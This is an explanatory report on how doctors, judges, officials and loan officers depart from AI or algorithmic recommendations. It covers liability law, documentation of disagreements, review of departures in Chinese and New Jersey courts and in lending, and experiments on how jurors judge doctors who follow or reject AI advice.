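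The second liability arises partly from a gap in the law. In England and Wales, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless, but courts have held that software is not a product under the Act. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, believes the Act would cover AI built into a physical product but mostly not AI sold on its own. A patient harmed by stand-alone diagnostic software would therefore have to prove that somebody was negligent, and the doctor is the easiest person to identify. The Law Commission plans to review this area. The EU has already revised its product liability directive to treat software as a product, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the change into national law.

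Phillips is wary of shifting all the blame to manufacturers. In a negligence case, a court can look at everyone involved, including the hospital staff who bought the system and the company that advertised it. She thinks doctors can reasonably say that they should not have to assess an AI product's safety, but that somebody in procurement should.

Medical Protection is right that doctors can face a claim whether they follow or reject AI advice, but their liability for rejecting it is narrower than it sounds. Under the *Bolam* test, named after a 1957 case, English law does not treat doctors as negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did, although a court may reject an opinion that does not stand up to logic. A doctor may therefore have acted appropriately in rejecting an AI recommendation that was also appropriate. Dr Parker would have a good defence in an English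 court as long as enough specialists would also have monitored the patient. Doctors can still be sued, and months of litigation are frightening even for those who win.

Phillips points out that there is not yet a body of case law on negligence in the use of medical AI, so doctors do not know what standard they will have to meet. She adds that courts consider guidance from professional bodies when deciding what a reasonable doctor would have done. Voluntary guidance can therefore acquire some legal force, which gives doctors reason to care about its exact wording.

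### A standard that moves

The standard of care depends on what other doctors do, so it will change as more of them use AI. David Simon, a law professor interviewed by Medical Economics (2025), expects AI to reshape it gradually, in some subspecialties before others. He thinks the standard will depend partly on how widely a doctor's peers use a tool and how the tool came to market. It could be unfair to small practices if courts expect every doctor to have the tools a wealthy hospital system can afford.

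SAN's *Move fast and heal things?* raises the possibility that patients and courts will eventually ask whether failing to use AI was itself negligent. For a doctor who does use it, the more pressing worry is ignoring advice that later proves correct. That worry is reasonable and will grow as the systems improve. If a tool has a long record of being right about similar patients, "I disagreed" will be a weaker answer than when the tool was new. The doctor will need to point to something the tool missed or a decision that was the patient's to make.

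For now, doctors who consult AI may take on a duty to document that their more cautious colleagues avoid, because FSMB's guidance on documenting a response applies only once a tool has produced a result. FSMB warns that doctors who underestimate AI may fail to take full advantage of tools that improve outcomes, but it doesn't ask doctors to document a decision not to use them.

### Two notes about the same patient

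A doctor's own note is usually the best evidence of why they departed from a recommendation. Suppose Dr Parker decides to monitor her patient and writes this in the chart:

> AI recommendation noted. Clinical judgement used. Will monitor.

The note is true and proves almost nothing. It does not record what PE-TER recommended or what Dr Parker knew that counted against it. The next doctor on duty cannot tell what to watch for, and a board could not distinguish her from someone who dismissed the recommendation unread. With a few more minutes, she could write the following (the clinical details are invented):

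> PE-TER recommends full-dose anticoagulation for a small clot in one minor lung artery. I agree about the clot but am not starting anticoagulation tonight. Blood pressure is 128/74, oxygen is 96 per cent on room air, and pulse is down from 118 to 98. Ultrasound of both legs shows no clot. The patient has chronic kidney disease and had a gut bleed two years ago that needed transfusion. PE-TER's output does not mention the bleed, and I cannot tell whether it was included. The clot could grow or another could form. I think a serious bleed is the greater danger, but this is a close call and guidelines allow either option. I told the patient that the AI system advised treatment and explained both risks. The patient understands, does not want anticoagulants after a bad experience with them, and also declined a shorter course. I am admitting the patient overnight, with observations every four hours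 and a review by Dr Lee at 8 a.m. A repeat leg ultrasound is booked for one week from now. Anticoagulation should start if oxygen falls below 92 per cent or a leg clot appears.

In the first paragraph, she accepts the diagnosis but disagrees with the recommended action, so nobody will waste time rechecking the scan. A colleague can check the facts in the second. If PE-TER's developers later confirm that it never considers previous bleeding, the hospital will know that she had good reason to depart from its advice and that other patients may be at risk.

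Because the guidelines are unsettled, admitting that the decision is close makes the note more believable than claiming certainty would, even if the admission seems to help the patient's lawyer. It also makes the note more useful to Dr Lee, who has to decide in the morning whether to continue. The sentence about guidelines also helps Dr Parker under the more lenient of FSMB's two tests, since she can use it to explain why her choice is acceptable without having to claim that PE-TER's is not.

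The patient's refusal is itself a reason to depart from the advice, and what she had been told is worth recording, because "patient declined" means little if she had heard only about the danger of bleeding. Finally, the plan replaces "will monitor" with a booked scan and a named doctor. These make monitoring more likely, which matters more to the patient than anything else in the note. In the Boston study of drug-interaction alerts, when clinicians promised to monitor a patient, the chart usually contained no record that they had.

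If part of Dr Parker's reason is that the patient looks better than she would expect from the scan, she should write that too, even if a reviewer gives it little weight.

### Whether the record helps the doctor

A doctor might reasonably fear writing this down. If the patient dies of a second clot, the note will show that Dr Parker knew about the recommended treatment and decided against it. The patient's lawyer can present PE-TER's advice as the opinion of an expert she ignored, and jurors who know about the death may find her reasoning less convincing than it was that night.

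The doctor gains less by leaving the AI's advice out of her note if it is recorded elsewhere. Hospital software often logs recommendations and responses. If it does, a lawyer may be able to show that PE-TER advised treatment whatever she writes, and the evidence would lack only her reasons for disagreeing. She could give them from memory two years later, but a court might discount them because she would by then have an obvious motive to remember good ones. When such a log exists, a note explaining the decision nearly always helps a doctor who had thought about it.

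A doctor who asks a chatbot a quick question and disregards the answer faces a different choice. The hospital's system may have no log of the exchange, so recording the disagreement may create evidence that would not otherwise exist. Under FSMB's guidance, the doctor should still record it. Many probably won't. The rule is easy to break unnoticed and risky to follow, so it will mostly burden conscientious doctors. But the chat history may survive on the company's servers or the doctor's phone, and a disagreement discovered there looks worse than one recorded in the chart.

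A note can hurt a doctor whose reasons were bad. If Dr Parker had rejected the advice because she disliked the software, an honest note would show that, which is part of why a board wants records. It is more troubling when a doctor decides carefully, writes candidly and then loses in court because the patient happened to be one of the unlucky ones. That risk is more a reason to change how courts treat such notes than a reason to stop writing them. Lawmakers who want to give the AMA some of what it seeks could provide that a recorded disagreement with an AI system is not in itself evidence of negligence. They should be careful about going further and granting immunity to anyone who writes a reason, because hospitals would soon supply a standard paragraph for doctors to paste into every chart.

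Doctors also have limited time. A full note is worth writing when rejecting the advice could lead to death or serious injury, or when another doctor will take over before the outcome is clear. A few words are enough for an alert about two tablets of the same drug, and writing more would take time away from patients.

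## How courts, agencies and lenders review departures

Courts, public agencies and banks are more likely to review departures routinely, whereas a doctor's note about rejecting AI advice may go unread unless the patient comes to harm. They differ in who reviews the decision, whether the review happens before the decision takes effect, what the reviewer sees and what standard the reviewer applies. These details affect how much trouble a departure causes the person who makes it. A manager who must approve a decision in advance can stop a mistake, but can also discourage someone who is right. An appeal court usually reviews a departure only after a judge has made an order.

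### Alerts in Chinese courts

In some Chinese courts, software compares a judge's draft judgment with earlier judgments in similar cases and sends an alert if the draft differs too much. Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, which draws on fieldwork and court documents, reports that judges must then justify the deviation to the court's leadership before they can proceed. Some platforms also propose a correction, so a judge who keeps the draft is rejecting a recommendation. The standard is consistency with similar cases, and court authorities often decide what counts as similar. Luo thinks this creates a presumption against independent reasoning.

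Not every court has worked this way. Li and Tian (2017), in *中国法院信息化发展报告*, a report on court technology, describe the warning as a reminder to the judge to double-check. The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* (2019) reported that some courts sent it to the judge's superiors instead, mainly in criminal sentencing. Judges interviewed for the article said the "similar" cases were often not similar enough. If the comparison behind an alert is equally poor, a judge may have to justify departing from irrelevant cases.

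Chinese courts built their AI systems separately, and *Smart courts, smart justice?* (Papagianneas, 2024) found that the systems can vary significantly between cities and regions. Press reports have sometimes made them sound more uniform. *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* (Chen, 2022) reported the Supreme People's Court's position that AI had a role in every verdict. A stronger claim in the press that year was that judges must explain in writing every time they reject the system's advice. Some courts may require this, but it is doubtful as a national rule. Luo describes a narrower requirement, that judges justify a deviation when it sets off an alert.

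National policy also gives judges a right to refuse AI. *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), issued by the Supreme People's Court, states that AI output is for reference only, that AI may never replace the judge, and that users may decline or stop using it. The court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must remain an aid and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

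The same 2022 policy encourages courts to develop warnings about deviating judgments. A judge can decline to use a research assistant, but probably cannot stop software from alerting the head of the division. Reforms that began in 2014 also made judges accountable for life for the quality of their cases, so a judge who changes a sound draft to avoid an argument with a superior is still responsible for the result.

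Chinese court leaders once had to sign off on judgments before they were valid. Reforms ended that system, but Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, explains that leaders may still supervise sensitive cases, including any that may conflict with an earlier decision of the same court or a higher one. They can read the file, attend the hearing or ask the judge to reconsider. Leaders who still disagree must refer the case to a meeting of professional judges or to the court's adjudication committee. The advice is non-binding and must go into the case file.

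A court in the city of Yibin built a platform that monitors the leaders too. When it flags a sensitive case, a leader must choose a response from a list, and the platform records any failure to respond. The court's rules forbid leaders to give oral instructions. In principle, this protects judges from private pressure. But Papagianneas relies mainly on official reports, which describe how the courts want the platforms to work. He also cites research that found leaders avoided leaving a record when they intervened, and a judge whose career depends on a leader has little reason to insist on a record.

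Chinese courts are also returning to advance checking. Since 2023 they have promoted a system in which leaders check judgments, alongside indicators that measure judges' work afterwards, according to Fan Chuanming's study of trial management, *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑* (2025). Fan warns that consistency with policy could displace consistency of legal principle. In a companion article, *被敞视的法官* (2025), he argues that digital supervision lets leaders watch a case throughout, which pushes judges towards rulings that are uniform only in form.

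Papagianneas and Junius (2023) argue in *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts* that these systems may be intended to discourage dissent, which critics often describe as an unfortunate side effect. If so, a low number of deviations shows that the system is achieving its purpose, but not that the judgments are good.

Liu (2026), in *The Reason-Giving Obligation of Differentiated Judgments and Its Logical Elaboration*, proposes that a judge who decides differently from similar cases should explain whether the difference lies in the facts, the weighing of values or the interpretation of the law. A judge with good reasons could meet this standard, and Liu thinks reasonable differences help refine the principle of treating like cases alike. The alert is enough for a reviewer who wants drafts close to the average, but applying Liu's standard would require reading the judge's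 explanation.

### Reasons for release in New Jersey

New Jersey reviews departures mainly through appeals. When its Bail Reform Act took effect in January 2017, the courts began using a risk assessment based on nine factors, such as age and previous convictions. The tool, an older kind of statistical score rather than current AI, rates each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and separately on the risk of a new crime. A separate framework combines the scores with the charges to recommend release, some level of monitoring, or detention.

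Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Notification to eligible defendant by court, conditions of release* (2021), a judge whose release order goes against the recommendation must explain why in the document that authorises the release. A separate provision requires reasons for detention.

In *State of New Jersey v. C.W.* (2017), a case in the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, prosecutors had charged a 20-year-old man with attempting to sexually assault a child. His risk scores were low, at 1 for missing court and 2 for new crime, but the recommendation was against release. The judge, apparently influenced by the low scores, rejected the recommendation and released him on conditions, without specifically explaining the rejection.

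The scores did not account for his juvenile record, which included an earlier attempted sexual assault and two probation violations. The one-page report also did not explain the recommendation, and it is hard for a judge to explain rejecting a recommendation without seeing its basis. Defence lawyers argued that certain charges automatically produced a detention recommendation, but the appeal court did not have enough information to decide whether they were right. In a later case before the Supreme Court of New Jersey, *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), the assessment recommended detaining a man because of a robbery charge, although he had the lowest possible score on both scales.

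The recommendation in C.W.'s case was ambiguous. The report advised against release but listed conditions to impose "if released", so a judge could have read it as offering two acceptable options. The courts' administrators later clarified that detention was the preferred option and dropped the conditions for the highest-risk defendants. They revised the framework again in 2022 (Grant 2022, in *Criminal Justice Reform*).

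The appeal court sent the case back for reconsideration. It held that appeal judges should generally consider only whether the trial judge abused his or her discretion, even if they would have decided differently, but should examine any legal errors afresh. The court also rejected the argument that a recommendation to detain creates a presumption that the defendant must overcome. A trial judge may treat the recommendation as sufficient initial evidence for detention but does not have to.

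A higher court can send a case back solely because the judge gave no explanation. In *State v. Baker* (2017), a trial judge had released a defendant against a recommendation without giving written reasons, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey ordered the judge to supply them. By then more than seven weeks had passed since the first appeal ruling, and the judge knew that prosecutors had challenged the release, so the explanation could easily be a rationalisation. A form that requires the judge to enter a reason before the release order can be issued would avoid this problem.

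Few departures reach an appeal court, but prosecutors and defence lawyers can argue about them at the hearing. In *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots*, Rengifo and colleagues (2021) studied a random sample of 372 hearings in two New Jersey courts. Prosecutors asked to depart from the recommended monitoring in 16 per cent of cases, and judges granted most of these requests, which increased supervision. The researchers also found signs of a reduced review in 39 per cent of hearings, using measures such as whether judges openly told defendants their risk scores. This figure measures how thoroughly judges reviewed cases, not how often they rejected recommendations.

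Green cites evidence that judges in several American jurisdictions often detain people despite an algorithmic recommendation to release them. A rule that required reasons only for lenient departures would not cover these decisions and would make detention the easier choice.

### Federal sentencing after Gall

American federal courts have long experience of reviewing departures from recommendations that involve no AI. Judges use sentencing guidelines to calculate a recommended range from the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal record. Since 2005 the guidelines have been advisory. (Lawyers call most sentences outside the range "variances" and use "departure" more narrowly.)

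In *Gall v. United States* (2007), the trial judge had sentenced a man to probation although the guidelines called for prison. The man had left a drug conspiracy long before prosecutors charged him, and had since built a law-abiding life. An appeal court overturned the sentence because it thought such a large departure required extraordinary circumstances. The US Supreme Court reinstated it. The Court held that appeal courts must review all sentences for abuse of discretion and may not presume that a sentence outside the guideline range is unreasonable. But the trial judge must calculate the range correctly and explain the sentence, and a major departure needs a more significant justification than a minor one.

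This sliding scale would also suit algorithmic recommendations. A judge who orders monthly reporting instead of weekly should need to write only a sentence of explanation, while one who jails a defendant recommended for release should need to write considerably more. This would spare people from writing long explanations of trivial differences and give reviewers more detail when the decision matters most.

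Federal judges must also give specific written reasons for sentencing outside the range, and the US Sentencing Commission collects them. The commission can see patterns across thousands of sentences, while the appeal court examines one at a time.

### Public agencies

Many governments give officials the right to override an algorithm without having anyone review how they use that right. Of the 41 policies on human oversight that Green surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stress human discretion and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". None of those 7 gives a standard for what counts as meaningful. An official who approves every result in a few seconds might technically comply with a ban on solely automated decisions.

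The policies in the "meaningful" group suggest that officials need the authority and competence to disagree, some understanding of how the system works, and access to other relevant information. An agency could check for all of these, though Green doubts they would improve decisions much. He would rather have agencies produce evidence that people can oversee a system, and submit that evidence for public approval, before adopting the system. This would shift some of the burden of justification from the official who departs to the agency that chose the tool.

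Allegheny County at least tracked its supervisors' overrides. Staff elsewhere have rarely changed the results of two older profiling tools, neither of which is current AI. Poland's labour offices formerly used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get, and clerks could change the result. In Catalonia, prison staff can change the risk level produced by RisCanvi, which estimates risks such as violence and reoffending.

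### Overrides of credit scores

Lenders review departures more systematically. A lender that uses a credit score sets a cut-off, which turns a prediction about repayment into a recommendation to approve or refuse. Bankers call an approval below the cut-off a low-side override and a refusal above it a high-side override.

American bank supervisors have long expected lenders to record overrides with specific reason codes, such as "error in credit file" or "large verified savings". If most overrides are coded "other", nobody can tell whether loan officers are following the bank's policy. Lenders should also track overrides by officer and branch, and compare repayment on low-side overrides (loans approved despite a score below the cutoff) with repayment on other loans. A rising override rate may mean that officers are ignoring the score, or that the score no longer suits the bank's applicants.

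Overrides also give loan officers room to discriminate. An officer might ask one applicant to explain a missed payment and refuse another without asking. Examiners therefore compare how often similar applicants of different races or sexes receive exceptions, and read the files to see whether the recorded reasons explain any gap. Mortgage lenders record applicants' race, but lenders generally may not ask about it for other consumer loans, so reviewers of those loans have had to estimate it from surnames and addresses.

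American law also entitles a refused loan applicant to the principal reasons for the refusal. If the applicant's score passed but a loan officer refused the loan anyway, those reasons must come from the officer's assessment, and the lender may not cite a plausible weakness in the credit score instead. This effectively bans lenders from inventing a justification after the fact, but reviewers can enforce the ban only if the file shows what the officer considered.

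| Setting | Who reviews | When | What the reviewer sees | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese deviation alerts, as Luo describes them | Court leaders | Before the judgment | The alert and the judge's justification | Consistency with similar cases |
| New Jersey pretrial release | An appeal court, if someone appeals | After the order | Written reasons and the hearing record | Abuse of discretion, with legal errors examined afresh |
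| Federal sentencing | An appeal court, if someone appeals | After sentencing | The guideline range, the reasons and the record | Abuse of discretion, with stronger reasons for larger departures |
| American consumer lending | The lender's managers and bank examiners | Mostly afterwards, across many loans | Scores, reason codes and repayment | Lending policy, losses and equal treatment |

### An audit of three loan officers

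Comparing staff can reveal patterns that no single file would show. Wu Yuhao (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing criminal judgments for five offences, including theft and fraud. Differences between judges explained 5 to 11 per cent of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed close to their colleagues' collective practice, and Wu suggests concentrating on the few who did not, especially those who deviated for several offences. But this comparison treats the collective practice as correct, and a judge who departs from it could be right.

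An audit can reveal more if it also tracks outcomes. Suppose a mortgage lender randomly assigns applications to three loan officers. Each handles 1,000 a year, 400 of them below the score's cut-off. A repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default costs 4, so lending is profitable if fewer than 20 per cent of borrowers default. The score predicts that 25 per cent of the applicants below the cut-off would default.

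| Officer (invented numbers) | Approved below the cut-off | Defaults among these | Refused above the cut-off | Defaults among those approved above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 400 | 2 | 30 of 600 | 34 of 570 |
| B | 80 of 400 | 12 | 30 of 600 | 34 of 570 |
| C | 4 of 400 | 1 | 90 of 600 | 30 of 510 |

B made the most overrides, 110 compared with 94 for C and 50 for A. B's low-side overrides also defaulted more often than A's, at 15 per cent against 10. A manager who looked only at those figures would tell B to be more like A. But the profits on the low-side overrides were

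A: 18 × 1 − 2 × 4 = 10

B: 68 × 1 − 12 × 4 = 20

B approved 60 more people than A from a similar pool and had 10 more defaults. That is a default rate of about 17 per cent on the extra loans, which are still profitable at that rate.

B may have noticed something that was not reflected in the score. If each of the 80 borrowers had a 25 per cent chance of defaulting, the expected number of defaults would be 20, and the chance of 12 or fewer would be only about 2 per cent. But B may simply have picked applicants just below the cut-off, whose predicted risk was lower than 25 per cent. The auditor should compare the defaults with the predicted risk of the people B approved. If B's borrowers did no better than predicted, the lender might do better to lower the cut-off than to credit B's judgement.

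C rarely approves anyone whom the score would refuse, which can make C look like the most careful of the three, but C also refused 90 applicants above the cut-off. As with jailed defendants, we can estimate how many of them would have defaulted only because assignment was random. C refused 60 more of these applicants than A did and had only 4 fewer defaults. If the other 56 would have repaid, C's caution cost the lender 40 units, which is 56 in lost profit minus 16 in avoided losses. A gap of 4 defaults could easily be chance, so the result justifies reading C's files but not yet disciplining C.

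The auditor should also check who received the exceptions. Suppose that, among applicants below the cut-off, B approved 60 of 240 white applicants and 20 of 160 Black applicants. White applicants would be twice as likely to get an exception, and B's profits would not justify that difference. The figures alone do not show whether B treated similar people differently, so someone has to compare the files.

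The audit would be much weaker without random assignment, since one officer might handle more of the applicants for whom the score is less accurate, such as the self-employed. Even with random assignment, the audit cannot show that a particular override was right, because low-risk applicants sometimes default and high-risk ones sometimes repay. It also measures only the outcomes the lender counts, and if managers judge officers on defaults alone, officers will learn to refuse doubtful applicants.

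### When almost nobody departs

A very low departure rate could mean that the recommendations are excellent, that staff have no time to question them, or that staff have learned that questioning them is more trouble than it is worth.

An independent check of the recommendations helps to distinguish these explanations. Suppose staff depart from 1 per cent of a system's recommendations, and the check finds that 10 per cent of all its recommendations are wrong. Even if every departure corrected a mistake, staff would have accepted nine in ten of the wrong recommendations. If only 1 per cent are wrong, the same departure rate might be ideal.

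Green cites research on London police using live facial recognition, in which officers judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. They were free to reject a match, so their agreement mostly showed too much confidence in the system.

Agreement can also rise for several reasons at once. Wu and Lin (2026), in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, found that judges accepted 75.8 per cent of Shanghai prosecutors' sentencing recommendations made with AI support and 65.6 per cent of those made without it. The AI may have improved the recommendations, or prosecutors may have used it in simpler cases. The system is also designed to help judges, so some of the agreement could come from both sides consulting the same software. Prosecutors found it very hard to deviate from the AI's number once they had seen it, even when the facts of a case might have justified doing so.

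Wu and Lin suggest requiring judges to form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. If the court also recorded that opinion, it could count how often judges changed their minds, which the final judgments do not show. Chinese courts with deviation alerts could similarly keep the draft that set off each alert. Experienced judges from another court could compare it with the final judgment without knowing which was which. If they usually preferred the final version, the alerts would be catching mistakes, but if they often preferred the draft, the court would have evidence that the alerts were making judges give up good decisions.

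## How patients, clients and jurors judge a departure after harm

A patient or juror usually judges a single departure and already knows that it ended badly, whereas an auditor with a year of loan files can count the departures that worked out as well as those that failed. Knowing the outcome makes the harm seem more predictable than it was and the decision seem worse, and people find this knowledge hard to ignore even when they try.

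### Knowing how it ended

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. He gave people a description of an unfamiliar event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and four ways it might have ended. He told some of them that one of the four had happened and told the others nothing about the ending. Those who were told an ending judged that it had been more likely all along, even when it was false. In another experiment he asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, and they still overestimated how well they would have predicted it.

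In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. In one of their cases, a physician goes ahead with a heart bypass that should relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, although 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. Students rated the decision worse if the man died than if he recovered. They understood that they had all the information the physician had, and those the researchers asked said outcomes should not affect their ratings.

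Hindsight bias and outcome bias call for different remedies. Suppose a doctor sends home a patient who has an 8 per cent chance of needing hospital care, the agreed threshold for admission is 10 per cent, and the patient dies. A juror with hindsight bias may put the risk at 15 per cent and conclude that the doctor should have admitted the patient. A juror with outcome bias may accept the figure of 8 per cent and still think the decision was poor. A note from that night showing how the doctor estimated the risk could correct the first juror's estimate, but it would not help with the second juror, who already accepts the doctor's figure.

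A bad outcome is sometimes relevant evidence, if the person judging does not know how careful the doctor was. Suppose that 10 per cent of decisions of some kind are careless, and that harm follows 30 per cent of the careless ones and 10 per cent of the careful ones. The chance that a decision was careless, given that it led to harm, is

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 25 per cent

Harm should therefore make us more suspicious, but three-quarters of the harmful decisions would still have been careful. Baron and Hershey's students could not defend their ratings this way, because they did not have to guess whether a decision was careful. Jurors who hear detailed evidence about what a doctor knew and did should also have much less need to guess this from the outcome.

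Hindsight is a particular problem in radiology because the images are kept. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality on an X-ray, even jurors can see it. They are then reluctant to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. In experiments on lawsuits against auditors, reported in *Juror decision-making in professional liability cases*, information about the outcome also biased jurors' views of how much work an auditor should do in general. *The influence of outcome knowledge on judges and jurors’ evaluations* (Lowe and Reckers, 2006) reviewed the research on auditors and described such effects as robust.

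When a doctor has rejected a correct AI warning, jurors need little hindsight to think the harm was foreseeable, because the system appears to have predicted it. But a system that gives many false warnings will also give some correct ones, and the jurors will be judging a case in which the warning was correct.

*Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* describes a policy at a hospital in Shenzhen under which a clinician who overrides a correct AI recommendation is liable for any resulting harm. This is reasonable if "correct" means that the recommendation was the only acceptable one on the evidence available at the time. If it means that the recommendation turned out to be right, liability depends on hindsight, and a doctor who examined the patient and had good grounds for disagreeing is as liable as one who never examined the patient.

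### Standard care and AI advice

In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen considered how American tort law would treat doctors who use AI. Because the law favours standard care, they expected that if a patient was injured, a doctor who had accepted an AI recommendation for a nonstandard treatment would run a greater risk of liability than one who had rejected it and given the usual treatment. If so, fear of lawsuits would discourage doctors from using AI to fit treatment to the individual, which might be what it does best.

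In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested whether potential jurors think this way. In March 2020 they recruited a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. They analysed the answers of 1,356, and most of those excluded had failed comprehension checks. Each participant read one of four versions of a case devised by Price and colleagues, in which a woman has ovarian cancer and her hospital routinely uses an AI system to recommend a dose of chemotherapy. The system recommends either the standard dose of 900 milligrams every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500. The doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

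Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. They published it in September 2026, but collected the data from the public in 2023 and from doctors in 2023 and 2024, so it may not reflect how people see current AI. The analysis covered 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 physicians at four German university hospitals. The mean ratings in both studies, with higher numbers meaning a more reasonable decision, were as follows:

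| AI's advice and doctor's response | Dose the patient received | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

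Tobia and colleagues call the American pattern "follow both": people gave a doctor credit for providing standard care and for following the AI's advice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, a doctor who accepted the advice got credit for both, and one who rejected it got neither. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the doctor could do only one of the two, so accepting and rejecting the advice earned similar ratings.

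In 2020, Americans rated a doctor's decision to give the standard dose 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it (5.77 − 4.55), and the difference for the nonstandard dose was also 1.22 (5.09 − 3.87). Giving the standard dose rather than the nonstandard one raised the rating by 0.68 points, whether or not the doctor followed the AI. In the 2023 American sample, following the AI raised the rating by 0.42 points and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. The four ratings were in the same order as in 2020, so the finding replicated, but the effect of following the AI was only about a third as large. Attitudes to AI may have changed in those three years, or the two survey companies may have recruited different kinds of people.

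These results count against Price and colleagues' prediction, at least for jurors. Rejecting nonstandard advice and giving the usual dose did not protect the doctor. In 2020 it was rated slightly lower than accepting the advice, and in 2023 there was no significant difference. But Price and colleagues were writing about the law, and in court a judge instructs the jury and experts argue about what standard care requires.

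Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the German physicians were also influenced by both factors, but their data fit a simpler account at least as well, in which the physicians just gave credit for following the AI. The physicians rated the doctor about as highly for accepting nonstandard advice as for accepting standard advice, and only accepting or rejecting the AI's advice had a statistically clear effect on their ratings. However, only about 60 physicians read each version, so the study could easily have missed an effect of standard care. The physicians were more lenient overall than laypeople, rating the decisions about two-thirds of a point higher than Americans did.

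The doctor who was rated low for rejecting standard advice gave a dose that neither the AI nor ordinary practice supported. In the 2021 study, it was five times the usual amount. That differs from rejecting AI advice in favour of another accepted treatment, as Dr Parker would in the invented case of the small lung clot by choosing monitoring, which the guidelines allow. The closest match to Dr Parker is the doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice. Participants in the later American sample rated that doctor at 5.03, compared with 5.45 for a doctor who gave the same dose with the AI's support, and both ratings are well above the middle of the scale.

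Participants may also have assumed that the rejected treatment would have worked. Tobia and colleagues themselves describe the advice as correct when the doctor rejected it and wrong when the doctor accepted it. Harm from one dose does not show that the other would have been safe, but it is natural to think so when an AI system recommended that dose. Baron and Hershey found a similar effect with gambles. People thought a choice was worse if they learned that the rejected option would have paid off.

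### A missed bleed in the brain

Radiology experiments come closer to having participants give a verdict. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public considered two lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. Depending on the version, the radiologist had no AI, an AI that also missed the problem, or an AI that found it. Some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes.

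In the brain-bleed case, the radiologist missed the bleed on the same scan in every version. Just over 56 per cent sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50 per cent when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75 per cent when the AI had found it.

Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and expect it to get everything right. But participants could have had better reasons for treating the cases differently. A warning gives a radiologist reason to look again, so missing the bleed after one may really be more careless. And if a good AI system also misses the bleed, it was probably hard to see. The experiment shows that the AI's answer affects blame, but not how much of that effect is a mistake.

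Telling participants how often the AI makes errors reduced blame. Where the AI had also missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third when participants were told the false omission rate, the proportion of scans an AI calls normal that contain an abnormality. When the AI has flagged a scan, the more useful figure is the false discovery rate, the proportion of its warnings that are false alarms.

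To illustrate what a jury could learn from each, suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans, 50 of which contain a bleed. It flags 45 of those and mistakenly flags 95 of the other 950.

False discovery rate: 95 / (45 + 95) ≈ 68 per cent

False omission rate: 5 / (5 + 855) ≈ 0.6 per cent

A radiologist who agrees with this AI that a scan is normal has strong support. Two in three of its warnings are false, so a radiologist who disagrees with a warning will usually be right. A juror who hears only that the AI found the bleed would not know this. The figure makes it easier to believe a radiologist who looked carefully and saw nothing, but it does not excuse one who dismissed the warning after a quick glance, because a third of the warnings are real and a missed bleed can cause brain damage.

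### Looking twice

The same team then varied what the radiologist did, in an experiment that appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the study. All 282 participants read about a patient who suffered irreversible brain damage after a radiologist found no bleeding on a brain scan that the AI had correctly flagged. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an earlier version of the paper, the patient had received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous to someone who is bleeding.

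In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's warning, and 106 of 142 participants (nearly 75 per cent) found a breach of the duty of care. In the other, the radiologist read the scan first without the AI and then again with its warning, and 74 of 140 (53 per cent) found a breach.

The radiologist who read the scan twice spent more effort and also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. Either could explain the result. A third version, in which the radiologist reads the scan twice after the warning, would help to separate them. The answer would matter to a hospital because a second reading takes a radiologist's time, whereas recording an opinion before switching on the AI may take very little. Even with two readings, a small majority thought the radiologist had fallen short.

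AJMC (2026) notes that the experiment leaves open whether reading twice would help when the AI misses the abnormality. Reading twice could conceivably make things worse for a radiologist who spotted something on the first reading and then dismissed it after the AI reported nothing.

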